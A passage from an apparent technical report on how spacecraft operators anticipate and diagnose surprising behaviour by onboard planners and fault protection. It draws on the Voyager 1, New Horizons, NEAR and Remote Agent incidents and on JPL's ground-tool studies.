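Some simplification is harmless, but it is hard to know how much. Javaux asked seven instructors and test pilots to rate how important it was for a pilot to know each condition in 268 Airbus A340 mode changes. He planned to keep the conditions that averaged above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. The experts agreed on some mode changes but differed widely on others. Crow and colleagues therefore proposed using a computer search to test whether the shortened model was still safe.

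Fault protection is a likely place for these gaps. An operator who has sent a heater command a hundred times, always in sunlight, has never seen the power limit affect the result, and she may forget the limit even if she once learned it. Javaux studied pilots, so applying his account to spacecraft is an inference.

### Applying the comparison to a planner

An autopilot has a fixed set of named modes. An onboard planner searches over priorities, time and energy to choose its response, and the result may not match any named mode. A second invented example shows how far the method still applies. A planner considers three activities in order of priority: a drive that needs 50 watt-hours, a panorama that needs 40, and a weather reading that needs 20. It adds each one if enough energy remains and never revises an earlier choice. The operator believes that when energy runs short, the planner drops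 the lowest-priority activities first.

| Energy available (watt-hours) | What the planner schedules | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| 110 or more | Drive, panorama, weather | Drive, panorama, weather |
| 90 to 109 | Drive, panorama | Drive, panorama |
| 70 to 89 | **Drive, weather** | **Drive only** |
| 50 to 69 | Drive only | Drive only |

With 85 watt-hours, the planner skips the panorama because it does not fit after the drive, then adds the less important weather reading, which does fit. The planner left out the weather reading when it had more energy, so an operator who saw this in the returned data might take it for a fault. A computer could find this disagreement between the operator's model and the planner before launch by checking the four ranges in the table, just as Rushby reduced altitude to near or not near.

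The method can still work with a planner in principle, but the models become much larger. If the planner can include or leave out each of 20 activities, there are more than a million combinations, even without counting start times. Rushby notes that programs routinely search tens of millions of states, but the number of states multiplies again when each activity can also run long or use more power than expected. Simulation is one way to handle quantities that change over time, and *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with model checking to look for automation surprises.

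A person cannot learn a million combinations, and the list would soon be out of date. An autopilot's modes stay the same from one flight to the next, but the ranges in the table hold only for these three activities and will change if the team shortens the panorama in the next plan. Rushby suggests that if even the simplest adequate mental model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably. A planner fails that test if its operators have to remember its states, but it might pass if they can remember a short rule instead.

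### The case for learning rules

The argument that operators need a model of the planner's rules, and not of its states, has five premises:

1. Operators have to judge a plan before they send it, because they can't correct the planner while it runs.
2. The planner's choices depend on the time and energy left at each moment, which operators know only roughly in advance.
3. Each plan contains different activities, so a list of outcomes learned from one plan does not carry over to the next.
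4. The procedure that turns activities, priorities and limits into a schedule stays the same until someone changes the software or its settings.
5. A person who knows this procedure can work out what the planner will do in situations she has never seen.

The first four follow from how the planner works. The fifth is a claim about people, and the nearest evidence comes from Mauro and colleagues. Besides the vertical navigation case, their pilots had the most trouble with a case in which the crew enters a new runway and the aircraft continues on its old heading because the change has left a gap in the route. Only 29% explained this consistently. Mauro and colleagues recommend training that doesn't cover the engineering in detail, but they did not test it, so their results don't show that teaching the rules would work.

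Knowing a rule may not be enough. In Sarter and Woods's aborted-takeoff test, some pilots knew the relevant rule but did not use it. A spacecraft operator would have to apply the planner's procedure to dozens of activities with uncertain values for time and energy, which she can't do reliably in her head. But she can use the rule to find limits that hold across many outcomes. In the three-activity example, the drive will run whenever at least 50 watt-hours are available, whatever happens to the panorama, and she can check that without predicting the whole schedule.

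Teaching operators rules instead of outcomes does not protect them from false beliefs, because they can simplify the rules, as the pilots in Javaux's account did. The belief that a planner cuts from the bottom of the list is one such simplified rule. It gives the right answer in three of the four energy ranges, so experience would mostly confirm it. Operators would still need practice with the uncommon cases in which a simplified rule fails.

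Rules and states are also less distinct than the argument suggests. Rushby's state machines consist largely of rules, and the operator's model of the planner has to include some states, such as how much energy is left. She does not need to memorise a list of outcomes, but she still needs to know the modes of the software beneath the planner. In the heater example, fault protection switched off the camera, and knowing the planner's priorities would not explain why.

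How well the fifth premise holds depends on the kind of planner. Perseverance's planner never revises a choice, so a person can follow it step by step, at least for a short plan. Another planner might compare thousands of complete schedules and choose the one with the highest total value. An operator could easily remember that rule, but could predict the result only by repeating the search.

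## Surprises discovered hours or days after the event

Even an operator who knows the rules of the onboard software will sometimes predict its behavior wrongly, and she usually finds out after the fact. A retrospective automation surprise is one that operators discover in data received after the action is over, when it is too late to stop it. In the earlier heater example, the operator learns that her camera is off only when the next telemetry arrives, when it may already have been off for a day.

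| | Pilot | Spacecraft operator |
|---|---|---|
| When the surprise is noticed | During the action or soon after it | When telemetry arrives, minutes to days later |
| Chance to intervene | Usually, if enough time remains | None for that action, only for what follows |
| Evidence | Live displays and the motion of the aircraft | Whatever the spacecraft recorded, kept and sent |
| How long a false belief about the machine's state lasts | Until the pilot notices the mismatch | At least until telemetry arrives, and perhaps through another plan |

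Pilots also often notice late what the automation has done, as the US incident reports showed. A clearer display or a more watchful pilot might have shortened that delay, but even the best display cannot show spacecraft operators data that has not yet reached Earth.

A pilot can also test a guess by pressing a button and watching the aircraft respond. A spacecraft operator has to wait for the response, and by the time her command arrives, the spacecraft's condition may no longer match the report she is working from. While she waits, she may have to write and send another plan. If that plan needs the camera, she will be surprised again.

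The last row of the table covers only beliefs about the machine's current state. A false belief about the machine's rules can last for years in either setting.

### How long a correction takes

The time between an unexpected action and the earliest possible correction is a sum of four parts:

**wait for a contact + light time down + analysis + light time up**

The result is a minimum because the spacecraft may also have to wait for its next scheduled chance to receive commands, and the first correction may not work.

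Light time is a small part of the delay between an unexpected event on a Mars rover and the team's correction. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* puts the signal time between Earth and Mars at three to 22 minutes. Suppose it takes 12 minutes, and the team needs 6.5 hours to analyse the data and write a plan, which was Perseverance's average planning time by January 2025. The team plans from the data returned by the decisional relay pass, which reaches Earth before the planning shift. If the event happens an hour before that pass, a correction can arrive about eight hours after the event. If it happens an hour after the pass, the team writes the next plan without knowing about it. Other passes may return the data sooner, but the planning shift after that one follows the next decisional pass, almost a sol after the event.

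For Voyager 1, light time makes up most of the minimum delay. NASA expects the probe to be one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, so in early October 2026 its signals take only minutes less than 24 hours to arrive. The table below assumes that an antenna is ready to receive the signal and, for comparison, that the analysis takes as long as it does for the rover.

| Event | Wait for contact | Light time down | Analysis | Light time up | Total |
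|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, one hour before the decisional pass | 1 h | 12 min | 6.5 h | 12 min | 7 h 54 min |
| Rover, one hour after the decisional pass | 23 h 40 min | 12 min | 6.5 h | 12 min | 30 h 34 min |
| Voyager 1 | None | 24 h | 6.5 h | 24 h | 54 h 30 min |

Light time accounts for 5% of the first total, about 1% of the second and 88% of the third. A faster planning process or an extra relay pass would therefore help a rover team a great deal and Voyager's team very little. Corrections often take longer than the minimum. Perseverance, for example, took seven sols to cross the sandy ripple that had stopped its drive.

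The delay is counted from when the spacecraft acts. If a command from the ground triggers the surprise, the team has already waited one light time for that command to arrive. For Voyager 1, a correction now reaches the spacecraft at least three days after the team sends such a command.

### Voyager 1 changes transmitters

On 16 October 2024, Voyager 1's team at JPL sent a command to turn on a heater. NASA reports that the spacecraft should have had ample power for it. The command took almost 23 hours to arrive and triggered fault protection, which lowered the data rate of the main radio transmitter, called the X-band transmitter after the frequencies it uses. A lower rate saves power but also changes the signal that antennas on Earth must look for.

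The team did not know about this until 18 October, when the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide group of large radio antennas, could not detect Voyager 1. The engineers guessed that fault protection had lowered the data rate, so they searched for the altered signal and found it later that day. The spacecraft otherwise seemed stable, and they began to investigate.

On 19 October, the signal appeared to stop entirely. The team suspected that fault protection had acted twice more, turning off the X-band transmitter and switching to the S-band transmitter. The S-band transmitter uses less power, but its signal is much fainter, and Voyager 1 had not used it to communicate with Earth since 1981. The engineers were not certain they could pick up the signal from so far away, but the network detected it.

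The signal that stopped reaching Earth on 19 October had stopped leaving Voyager 1 almost 23 hours earlier. On 18 October, the engineers judged the spacecraft to be stable, which fitted the signal they had. But that signal was nearly a day old, so the spacecraft may have already changed transmitters or been about to.

The team chose to leave the X-band transmitter off because nobody yet knew what had triggered fault protection. On 22 October it sent a command to confirm that the S-band transmitter was working, and NASA dates its renewed contact with the spacecraft to 24 October. The team then knew which transmitter was on, but still did not know why. According to a later NASA account, the weak S-band signal prevented the team from receiving science data or information about the spacecraft's engineering status. The engineers turned the X-band transmitter back on in November and resumed collecting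 science data in the week of 18 November, about a month after the heater command. Because of light time, a correction would have taken at least two days, but the team spent most of that month on careful diagnosis and repair.

The software seems to have acted as designed. When fault protection detected too little power, it was supposed to turn off systems the spacecraft did not need to keep flying. The team had already turned off all of those except the science instruments, so fault protection switched to the weaker transmitter instead. Even an engineer who knew this rule perfectly could have been surprised, because years of switching off equipment had changed what the rule would do.

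The error more likely came from the ground team's power estimate. Voyager 1 loses about four watts a year, its engineers manage power in fractions of a watt, and their models have to allow for old parts that do not always behave as expected. But NASA does not say whether the heater actually left the spacecraft short of power, so the fault protection limit may instead have been too strict.

### New Horizons enters safe mode before Pluto

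NASA launched New Horizons in 2006 to make the first visit to Pluto. The probe could not stop there, so its operators at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) had one chance to collect the data. They put the observations into a nine-day command sequence called CORE, due to start on 7 July 2015 (Bowman, 2023, *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*). On 4 July, ten days before the flyby, the team lost contact with the probe while sending this sequence to its main computer.

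A signal took about four hours and 25 minutes to travel one way. In the timeline below, the times for events at the spacecraft come from adding or subtracting that delay.

| Eastern time, 4 July 2015 | At the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 4:21 a.m. | Normal flight | The team starts sending CORE |
| About 8:45 a.m. | The first commands arrive | The team waits for confirmation |
| About 9:30 a.m. | The main computer overloads, and the backup takes over in safe mode | The team expects a normal upload |
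| By about 10:50 a.m. | The backup computer is transmitting to Earth | The team still expects a normal upload |
| 1:10 p.m. | Safe mode | Telemetry confirms that the commands arrived |
| 1:54 p.m. | Safe mode | The signal stops |
| 3:11 p.m. | Safe mode | The backup computer's signal arrives |

For more than four hours, the team believed that the upload was going well when it had already failed. The confirmation at 1:10 p.m. was accurate, but it described the spacecraft as it had been before the overload. By the time the signal stopped on Earth, the backup computer had been transmitting for about three hours, and its signal was on the way. (NASA's statement that weekend, which Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby*, reproduces, gives 3:15 p.m. for the return of contact.)

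The controllers knew none of this. Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, recounts what they thought. They first suspected the ground station, where most signal losses originate, but its checks came back normal. Some wondered whether the spacecraft had hit something. The last telemetry offered a better clue. It showed the main computer compressing 63 old images to free memory while also storing the new commands, and both jobs were demanding. Brian Bauer, the engineer who had written the automatic recovery procedure, suggested that the computer had restarted, in which case a signal from the backup computer should arrive within 60 to 90 minutes. The signal arrived within that time.

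Bauer's explanation was right, but the team still had to repair the spacecraft. New Horizons was spinning with no active command sequence, and the flyby files on the main computer were gone. Bowman's team divided the time left before CORE into four signal round trips of about nine hours each, used three for the recovery and kept the fourth in reserve. The team sent the first recovery commands at 3:40 a.m. on 5 July and confirmed just over 23 hours later that the main computer was back in control. CORE started on time on 7 July.

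The mission lost two days, 22 hours and 38 minutes of planned activity to the anomaly. Lakdawalla's notes from a NASA briefing, published as *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (2015), report that 30 of 496 observations were lost, none of them required for the mission's main goals. The lost observations included the last and most sensitive planned search for new moons, which Stern and Grinspoon say no later observation could replace. Stern and Grinspoon also say the team saved all 63 images in the interrupted compression job, but Bowman reports that part of a data set was unrecoverable.

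When the software could no longer detect the main computer's regular sign of activity, it handed control to the backup as designed, which Bowman calls "the nominal response". NASA concluded that no hardware or software fault had occurred and traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands. The people who wrote them had scheduled two jobs at the same time, which was more than the processor could handle.

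The same overload would have produced a different response three days later, because New Horizons had an encounter mode for the flyby itself. If a computer had reset in that mode, the software would have resumed the observations after about seven minutes instead of waiting in safe mode. An operator therefore had to know the mode as well as the fault to predict what the spacecraft would do.

The mission's planners had allowed for a surprise of this kind. They estimated that the team would need about four days to recover from a fault it had never seen in flight. Most of the essential observations began three days before the closest approach, so the planners scheduled CORE to start seven days before it.

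### NEAR aborts its burn

On 20 December 1998, another APL spacecraft, Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR), was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to catch up with the asteroid Eros. The engine started at 5:03 p.m. Eastern time and shut down within a fraction of a second.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) reports the findings of the investigating board, which identified two mistakes on the ground. Engineers had set a safety limit on sideways acceleration too low, so the normal jolt of the engine starting made the software abort the burn. The software then ran a prepared script of commands for an aborted burn, but the script lacked a command to return control of the spacecraft's orientation from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, which turn the spacecraft by changing their own spin and use no fuel.

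News of the abort reached Earth 20 minutes and 42 seconds later, and the signal disappeared within the next minute. According to NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998), the team tried to restore contact, expecting that NEAR had aborted the burn and entered safe mode. NEAR had done both, but it only briefly kept its solar panels towards the Sun and waited, as a spacecraft in safe mode should.

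The thrusters had started to turn the spacecraft towards its safe orientation. The script cut their power after 24 seconds. The turn was too fast for the reaction wheels to stop, and NEAR turned past the Sun. The software detected too much momentum and prepared to remove it by firing the thrusters, a procedure called a momentum dump. The first dump began 38 minutes after the abort. For a few seconds after it ended, the thrusters still had power and still controlled the spacecraft's orientation. They fired to turn it back towards the Sun, which added momentum and set off another dump.

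Fault protection detected the heavy thruster use and switched to a backup control computer. This restored the reaction wheels and should have ended the problem, but the dumps continued. After five switches, the software reached its limit on such interventions and let later dumps run uninterrupted. Low voltage had already caused the spacecraft to switch off its data recorders 59 minutes after the abort, erasing their data.

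The ground team heard from NEAR again at 8 p.m. on 21 December, after 27 hours of silence. The spacecraft had a full battery and was stable, as it probably had been for about 18 hours. It had carried out 15 momentum dumps and used 29 kilograms of fuel, leaving enough for the mission but almost no margin. The team worked out the cause of the abort within two days and fired the engine successfully on 3 January 1999. NEAR's arrival at Eros was delayed by 13 months, to February 2000.

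The board never fully explained the long recovery. It spent about six weeks reconstructing the timeline from fragments left in the computers' memories and ran more than 128 simulations. These reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes, but the simulated spacecraft then recovered quickly unless the investigators added another fault. They found no evidence of such a fault in the hardware.

The silence was also much shorter than the time the team had held its false beliefs. NEAR had fired the same engine once before, in July 1997, and the data showed a similar sideways jolt. The team had that data for 17 months, but nobody recognised what it meant for the safety limit. The abort script for the earlier burn had contained the missing command, and the board could not establish when or why it disappeared. The team had simulated the planned burn but not an abort. When investigators later simulated aborts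 with the faulty script, every run showed its disastrous effect.

It is harder to say whether NEAR's software acted as designed. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the autonomy system, which included fault protection, did everything it was designed to do and nothing it was not supposed to do. They also call its failure to prevent the fuel loss a "clear design flaw". Its actions kept the battery from draining completely, but may have prolonged the recovery. The investigation also found 17 software errors, including one that could cause a wheel spinning at its maximum speed to be reported as stationary. The autonomy system may therefore have worked as designed even though some of the software it depended on did not, and working as designed does not mean that it responded well.

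### Whether delay makes a surprise worse

Retrospective surprises are arguably worse because they cause irreversible losses. NEAR burned most of its lost fuel before anyone on Earth knew that its thrusters were firing. Even a successful correction can come too late to recover missed observations, and on New Horizons each attempt took nine hours of the three days available.

Light time was not the main problem for NEAR, however. Had the radio link survived, an instant reply from controllers could have reached the spacecraft 41 minutes after the abort, during the first momentum dump and probably before most of the fuel loss. Controllers would still have needed to know which command was missing, but the 27-hour loss of contact left them no chance to find out in time.

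The counterargument is that spacecraft operators have time and resources that pilots lack. At Bangalore the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. After New Horizons went silent, the team could consult the engineer who had written the recovery procedure, call a review board, and test each set of recovery commands before sending it. Stern and Grinspoon say the recovery would have taken days longer without the second spacecraft simulator, which the mission had built years earlier. Voyager's engineers had time to reject a quick fix that might have triggered fault protection again.

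These advantages come from having a spacecraft that can keep itself safe while people think, not from the delay. A team with an instant link to a spacecraft in safe mode would have the same colleagues, simulators and records, and could also intervene immediately. NEAR's team had plenty of time on 20 December, but the spacecraft was using up fuel in the meantime. New Horizons was safe, but the flyby date could not move, so its team had to do what Stern and Grinspoon describe as several weeks of work in three days.

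Delay does help indirectly by encouraging preparation. Bowman says that long light times were one reason her team replaced most of its live commands with timed sequences, which were easier to verify in advance. The same concern led the team to leave several days for recovery before the essential Pluto observations. But the New Horizons team still missed the timing flaw in its commands, and NEAR's team had a simulator that could have exposed the faulty script but did not use it to check the script.

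Records help only if they survive and someone collects them. New Horizons' last telemetry pointed to the cause within an hour or so, but the loss of NEAR's recorders left part of its behaviour unexplained after almost a year. NEAR's operators also lost evidence by overwriting some of the spacecraft's command memory and failing to download other parts. In February 1999 one of its computers restarted by itself, and the team discovered this the following day. The team had not saved a copy of that computer's memory since the failed burn, and after the restart they could no longer examine it.

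On balance, late discovery makes a surprise more harmful when the spacecraft is losing something it cannot replace. It does less harm when the spacecraft is stable and no deadline is near, and operators may then have time to reach a better diagnosis than a pilot could in flight. This judgement rests on three spacecraft that survived. Missions that permanently lost contact leave fewer records, so these cases probably make recovery look easier than it is.

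All three surprises also came from fault protection, and operators could not overlook them because each involved the loss of a signal. A planner can surprise operators without any loss of signal. If it moves an observation to save energy, operators receive a healthy signal at the next contact but find a schedule they did not expect, and an analyst has to decide whether anything went wrong.

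## Telling unexpected but correct behaviour from a fault

When an analyst finds an unexpected schedule in a healthy spacecraft's data, she has to work out what the right schedule would have been before she can say that anything went wrong. A command sequence specifies the right schedule in advance, but a planner's schedule can be right by one standard and wrong by another.

### Four meanings of "correct"

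An analyst could call a planner's behaviour correct for any of these reasons:

1. It followed its code, producing the schedule that its instructions yield from the data it received.
2. It satisfied the uplinked goals as far as the constraints allowed.
3. It did what the operators meant by those goals.
4. It did what the operators would have chosen if they had had the information onboard at the time.

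Three invented cases, in which a spacecraft observes plumes of gas on Neptune's moon Triton, show how these come apart.

A planner can follow its code and still miss a goal. Suppose a planner, like Perseverance's, never moves an activity after placing it. It schedules an hour of mapping at noon, the earliest free slot, although the mapping could run at any time that afternoon. A less important plume observation can only run at noon, so the planner leaves it out. Both would have fitted if the mapping had started at one o'clock. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues note that planners built on rules of thumb connect goals to decisions only imperfectly.

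A planner can also satisfy the goals without doing what the operators meant. For example, if scientists ask for ten plume observations, meaning ten different plumes, the spacecraft may photograph one plume ten times. In *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) warn that people may be unable to state formally what they want, or may not fully understand the trade-offs.

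In the last case, the scientists deliberately rank a large plume above a small one. When the spacecraft arrives, its images show that the large plume has almost died out and the small one has become a tall eruption. The planner has no rule for comparing them, so it photographs the higher-ranked plume first and runs out of time for the other. This is what the scientists intended when they sent the plan, but they would have reversed the order if they had seen the new images.

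A planner can make a reasonable decision based on faulty data. If a broken sensor shows that the battery is nearly empty, the planner may cancel the day's observations unnecessarily, but operators given the same reading might have done the same. The sensor still needs attention, so an analyst has to assess the planner's decision and the spacecraft's health separately.

She also needs different evidence for each standard. If she has the inputs the planner used, she can run the same software on the ground to test whether it followed its code. To see whether it met its goals, she compares the executed schedule with the uplinked plan. Only the people who set the goals can say what they meant, and anyone judging what they would have chosen needs the information the spacecraft had.

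### From "nominal" to "in family"

Operators call a spacecraft's behaviour nominal when it matches what they expected. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023), a summary of research on ground tools for autonomous spacecraft, concludes that "nominal" becomes "in family" when the spacecraft has an onboard planner. The behaviour then has to fall within a range of outcomes that simulation or experience shows to be acceptable, rather than match a single prediction.

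The three-activity planner from the earlier example shows why one prediction is not enough. Its activities are a drive (50 watt-hours), a panorama (40) and a weather reading (20). Suppose the team expects the rover to start the day with 88 to 92 watt-hours.

| Energy at the start (watt-hours) | Schedule | Energy left at the end (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | Drive, weather | 18 |
| 89 | Drive, weather | 19 |
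| 90 | Drive, panorama | 0 |
| 91 | Drive, panorama | 1 |
| 92 | Drive, panorama | 2 |

If the rover starts with one watt-hour less, it makes a different observation and finishes with 19 watt-hours more than it otherwise would have. An engineer who expected the panorama and an empty battery would find no panorama and some charge left, although nothing had gone wrong.

An engineer can misjudge a reading if she treats the range as a single band. A final reading of 10 watt-hours lies between the extremes, yet none of these schedules ends there. A reading of 19 is normal after the weather observation but would be hard to explain after the panorama. To judge the battery, she first has to find out which activities ran.

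Vaquero and colleagues designed a tool that filters the simulated predictions by what the spacecraft detected. If it detected a plume, for example, the tool leaves out every simulation without one. Operators can also filter by the planner's decisions. JPL found that once operators have reconstructed the schedule that ran, onboard autonomy doesn't directly affect much of their remaining work, such as checking the health of each subsystem.

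Simulations cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, so a sound response to an unforeseen event will fall outside the family. Simulations that use the same planner also reproduce its flaws, so an in-family result can still be wrong. The planner that scheduled mapping at noon, for example, would lose the plume observation in the simulations as well as in flight. The team therefore has to look at the simulated outcomes before uplink and decide whether it would accept them. In the process that Castano, Vaquero and colleagues propose, the team does this, adjusting the goals and repeating the simulations until it is satisfied.

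### How a planner can hide a failing part

A spacecraft can also stay in family while one of its parts is failing. Suppose the battery in the example supplies 115 watt-hours at first, 100 some months later, and 85 later still. At 115 the planner runs all three activities, at 100 it drops the weather reading, and at 85 it drops the panorama and restores the weather reading. If the team judges each schedule against those of recent weeks, its standard will fall along with the battery's capacity.

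Engineers can look for such a decline by comparing each part's performance with what the executed activities should have required. The drive and the weather reading together should use 70 watt-hours. If the stored energy falls by 80 watt-hours, the battery or something drawing on it needs investigation, even if the schedule looks ordinary. Castano, Rossi and colleagues want power, thermal and data-storage engineers to have tools that find simulations of similar schedules and make this comparison.

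A failing detector is harder to catch because it looks like a working detector with nothing to detect. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues consider a spacecraft that looks for plumes on Triton and reports none. There may be no plumes, the detection threshold may be too high, or the sensor's gain may be wrong. The images would help to show which, but the spacecraft can't send them all. Castano and colleagues propose combining the results of many passes with estimates of how common plumes are and how often the detector makes mistakes.

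To see how this works, suppose that a plume is visible on half of all passes and that a working detector misses one plume in ten. A working detector then finds nothing on a given pass with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. Suppose also that the engineers began with a 2% suspicion that the detector was set so badly that it would never find anything. After *n* passes without a detection, the probability that the detector is at fault is

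**0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.55ⁿ)**

This comes to about 4% after one pass, 42% after six and 89% after ten. A single empty pass is normal, but a long run of them is not. The calculation assumes that each pass is an independent chance to see a plume. If Triton's plumes were all inactive for a season, a working detector would also find nothing in ten passes, and the calculation would wrongly indicate a fault. Sending back a few images from the empty passes would test this directly.

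The argument for taking hidden failures seriously is based on how planners work, not on a count of failures they have hidden in flight. Such a count would be hard to make because it could include only the failures that someone eventually found.

### Remote Agent's deadlock

Remote Agent, software that NASA tested on Deep Space One in 1999, had a real fault whose first sign was a missing command. The software combined a planner, an executive and a program that diagnosed failures. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, it could command a spacecraft by goals and recover from faults, and its flight test ran from 17 to 21 May.

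The test began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for most of a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's announcement, the team detected a problem at 7 a.m. on Tuesday. Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to shut down as expected.

The longer engine run could, by itself, have been a legitimate change of plan. But the executive, the component that issued commands, had stopped, although other parts of Remote Agent were still working. If it had been following a revised plan, it would have kept issuing other commands.

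The cause was a missing piece of synchronisation in the executive, which ran several threads, or streams of instructions that take turns on the processor. Its programmers had left out a critical section, a stretch of code that one thread must finish before another can interfere. Without it, two threads could block each other as follows:

1. Thread A checks for news from thread B, finds none, and prepares to wait for a signal.
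2. Before A starts waiting, B takes over the processor and sends the signal.
3. No thread is waiting for the signal, so it is lost, and B begins to wait for A.
4. A resumes and waits for the signal that B has already sent.

Neither thread can continue, a condition called deadlock. It happens only if B takes its turn in the brief gap between A's check and A's wait, so testing could miss it. McHale, a trade journalist, quotes Nicola Muscettola of the experiment team as saying they ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never saw the bug. If those runs had reproduced flight conditions exactly, the chance of a deadlock would be below roughly one in 1,000 per run, with 95% confidence. Either the flight was unlucky or the timing onboard differed from that on the ground.

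The team identified the bug within days. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*, a log from the mission, says that the bug was easy to correct but that too little time remained in the experiment to fix it and continue. The team instead had Remote Agent make a new plan and fly the spacecraft for six more hours on Friday 21 May. Separately, NASA researchers found the deadlock in the code by model checking, the exhaustive search that Rushby used on autopilots. The same technique had exposed an error of the same form in another part of the software two years earlier.

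Remote Agent's code allowed the deadlock, so the software followed its code throughout, even though it stopped pursuing its goals and failed to meet them. An engineer who confirms only that software followed its code has therefore ruled out little more than a hardware error.

Compared with the 3,000 ground runs, the deadlock would have been out of family, but so would a sensible response to an event that nobody had simulated. To tell the two apart, the team needed evidence of what was happening inside the software, and the parts of Remote Agent that were still working helped to supply it.

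### JPL's Neptune-Triton user study

According to JPL, a JPL workshop in October 2017 identified operators' and scientists' trust in onboard autonomy as a problem to solve. The research that followed included a user study in which Castano, Vaquero and colleagues asked people to plan a Triton flyby and then work out what an autonomous spacecraft had done.

Four of the six participants came from JPL flight projects: an instrument scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, a scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The study lasted three days, with sessions on choosing goals, examining simulations before uplink, and analysing the returned data. The tools were click-through prototypes, which a facilitator operated at the participants' request.

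The participants first received data showing an unexpected plume. The researchers guided them towards adding an observation that the spacecraft would make only if it found that the plume still existed. This observation conflicted with others already in the plan. In the simulated flight, the plume was still there and the spacecraft photographed it. The researchers then injected a camera reset, which left the spacecraft able to photograph only the less important of two features from the original plan. To an analyst who didn't know about the reset, the planner would have appeared to ignore the priorities.

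#### The 2% outcome

Early in planning, the tools showed participants a rough estimate based on the most likely course of events, and later the results of 10,000 simulations in which conditions varied. The scientists had first assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three of the observations they wanted, and had argued about which to prefer. The later results showed a 2% chance of making all three.

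This outcome would have occurred in about 200 of the 10,000 simulations, but it could not appear in an estimate based on the most likely case. One scientist objected that a team might spend a month arguing over the choice, only to learn that it might not be necessary. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues concluded that planners should see more simulation results earlier, to inform the discussion and to look for ways to make the good outcome more likely. Seeing rare outcomes early should also help with downlink, because an analyst who had seen only the most likely plan might mistake a complete set of observations for an error in the records.

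#### From almost 100% to 70%

Another scientist agreed to add a new observation, which lowered the estimated chance of completing the scientist's original observation from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt this compromised the original observation, even though it was still likely to happen. The group discussed several compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The scientist said they would have pushed harder if the original targets had been very important and there had been no later chance to photograph them.

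The team argued about the observation's rank and its odds, not about whether it was in the plan, as they would have on a conventional mission. If the spacecraft had then missed the observation, the planner might still have done what the team agreed to, but only in the sense that they had accepted a 30% risk of a miss. Some scientists also doubted the odds, because they came from models of poorly understood parts of the solar system.

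#### What six participants can show

Castano, Vaquero and colleagues call the study qualitative and its findings preliminary. Such a study is good at exposing design problems, because one scientist can show that a useful prediction arrives too late, and adding participants would not invalidate that observation. The study also shows that a small group of specialists could get through one scenario with these tools.

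The study cannot show how often operators would reach the right explanation, or whether they would do better than with existing tools, because it had no comparison group, a third of the participants came from the research team, and a facilitator operated the software. A more basic limit is that the spacecraft's unexpected choice had an innocent explanation, so a person who trusted every decision would have judged the planner correctly. To measure whether operators can tell correct behaviour from a fault, researchers would have to mix sound but surprising schedules with faulty ones and count both false alarms and misses.

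JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) describes a second, more demanding simulation, in which eight scientists and operators analysed data from two simulated Triton flybys. Competing goals made the schedules hard to understand intuitively, and the participants also had several onboard anomalies to investigate. JPL reports that the tools supported the work and helped users gain trust in the autonomy, but gives no rate of correct diagnoses. Castano, Rossi and colleagues likewise say that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy here, because an operator who trusts a planner more will miss its faults unless she also knows when not to trust it.

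### Reconstructing the plan

JPL proposed a plan-reconstruction tool to give analysts the evidence they need. It displays what the planner scheduled, what the spacecraft carried out, and how resources such as energy changed. An operator can play back the plans to see when the schedule changed, then compare the result with the most similar simulations. The tool takes the start, end and status of each activity from event records that the spacecraft already sends, so, according to JPL, the flight software doesn't need to change.

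Where measurements are missing, the tool estimates the spacecraft's state with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value from a model and corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives. The filter reuses the planner's models, which saves work and makes the tool easier to adopt, but an error in those models could affect both the planner's choices and the analyst's understanding of them. The measurements can reveal the error only if enough of them reach Earth.

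A second view, the Downlink Inspector, shows why the planner scheduled a task at a given time. It lists each task's priority, the order in which the planner considered them, and when the constraints would have allowed each to run. For the rover with 89 watt-hours, it would show that the drive left 39, one too few for the panorama but enough for the weather reading. Perseverance's team has a similar explanation tool called Crosscheck.

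Castano, Rossi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a browser-based prototype of the reconstruction tool was in testing. JPL planned to use the work on projects including CADRE, a team of small lunar rovers. The studies of these tools used simulated spacecraft, but Perseverance's planner has since built up a flight record.

JPL also recommends a new role, the autonomy engineer, covering both uplink and downlink. Before uplink, the autonomy engineer oversees the merging of everyone's goals into one plan and is responsible for how the autonomous system behaves as a whole. Afterwards, the engineer can compare what the spacecraft did with what the team intended, and explain the planner to colleagues who are used to fixed sequences. For example, someone who understands the planner can check whether a missing panorama noticed by a scientist is connected to the healthy battery seen by a power engineer.

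Castano, Rossi and colleagues say that early user studies showed the autonomy engineer role "greatly facilitated operations". In the six-person study, though, the autonomy engineer was a member of the research team, and a newly trained one might have helped less. A team that relies on one specialist also loses that expertise when the person is off shift or leaves the mission. JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) recommends training operations teams on autonomy early, which would give more of the team some of that expertise.

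## How Perseverance's team learned to anticipate its onboard planner

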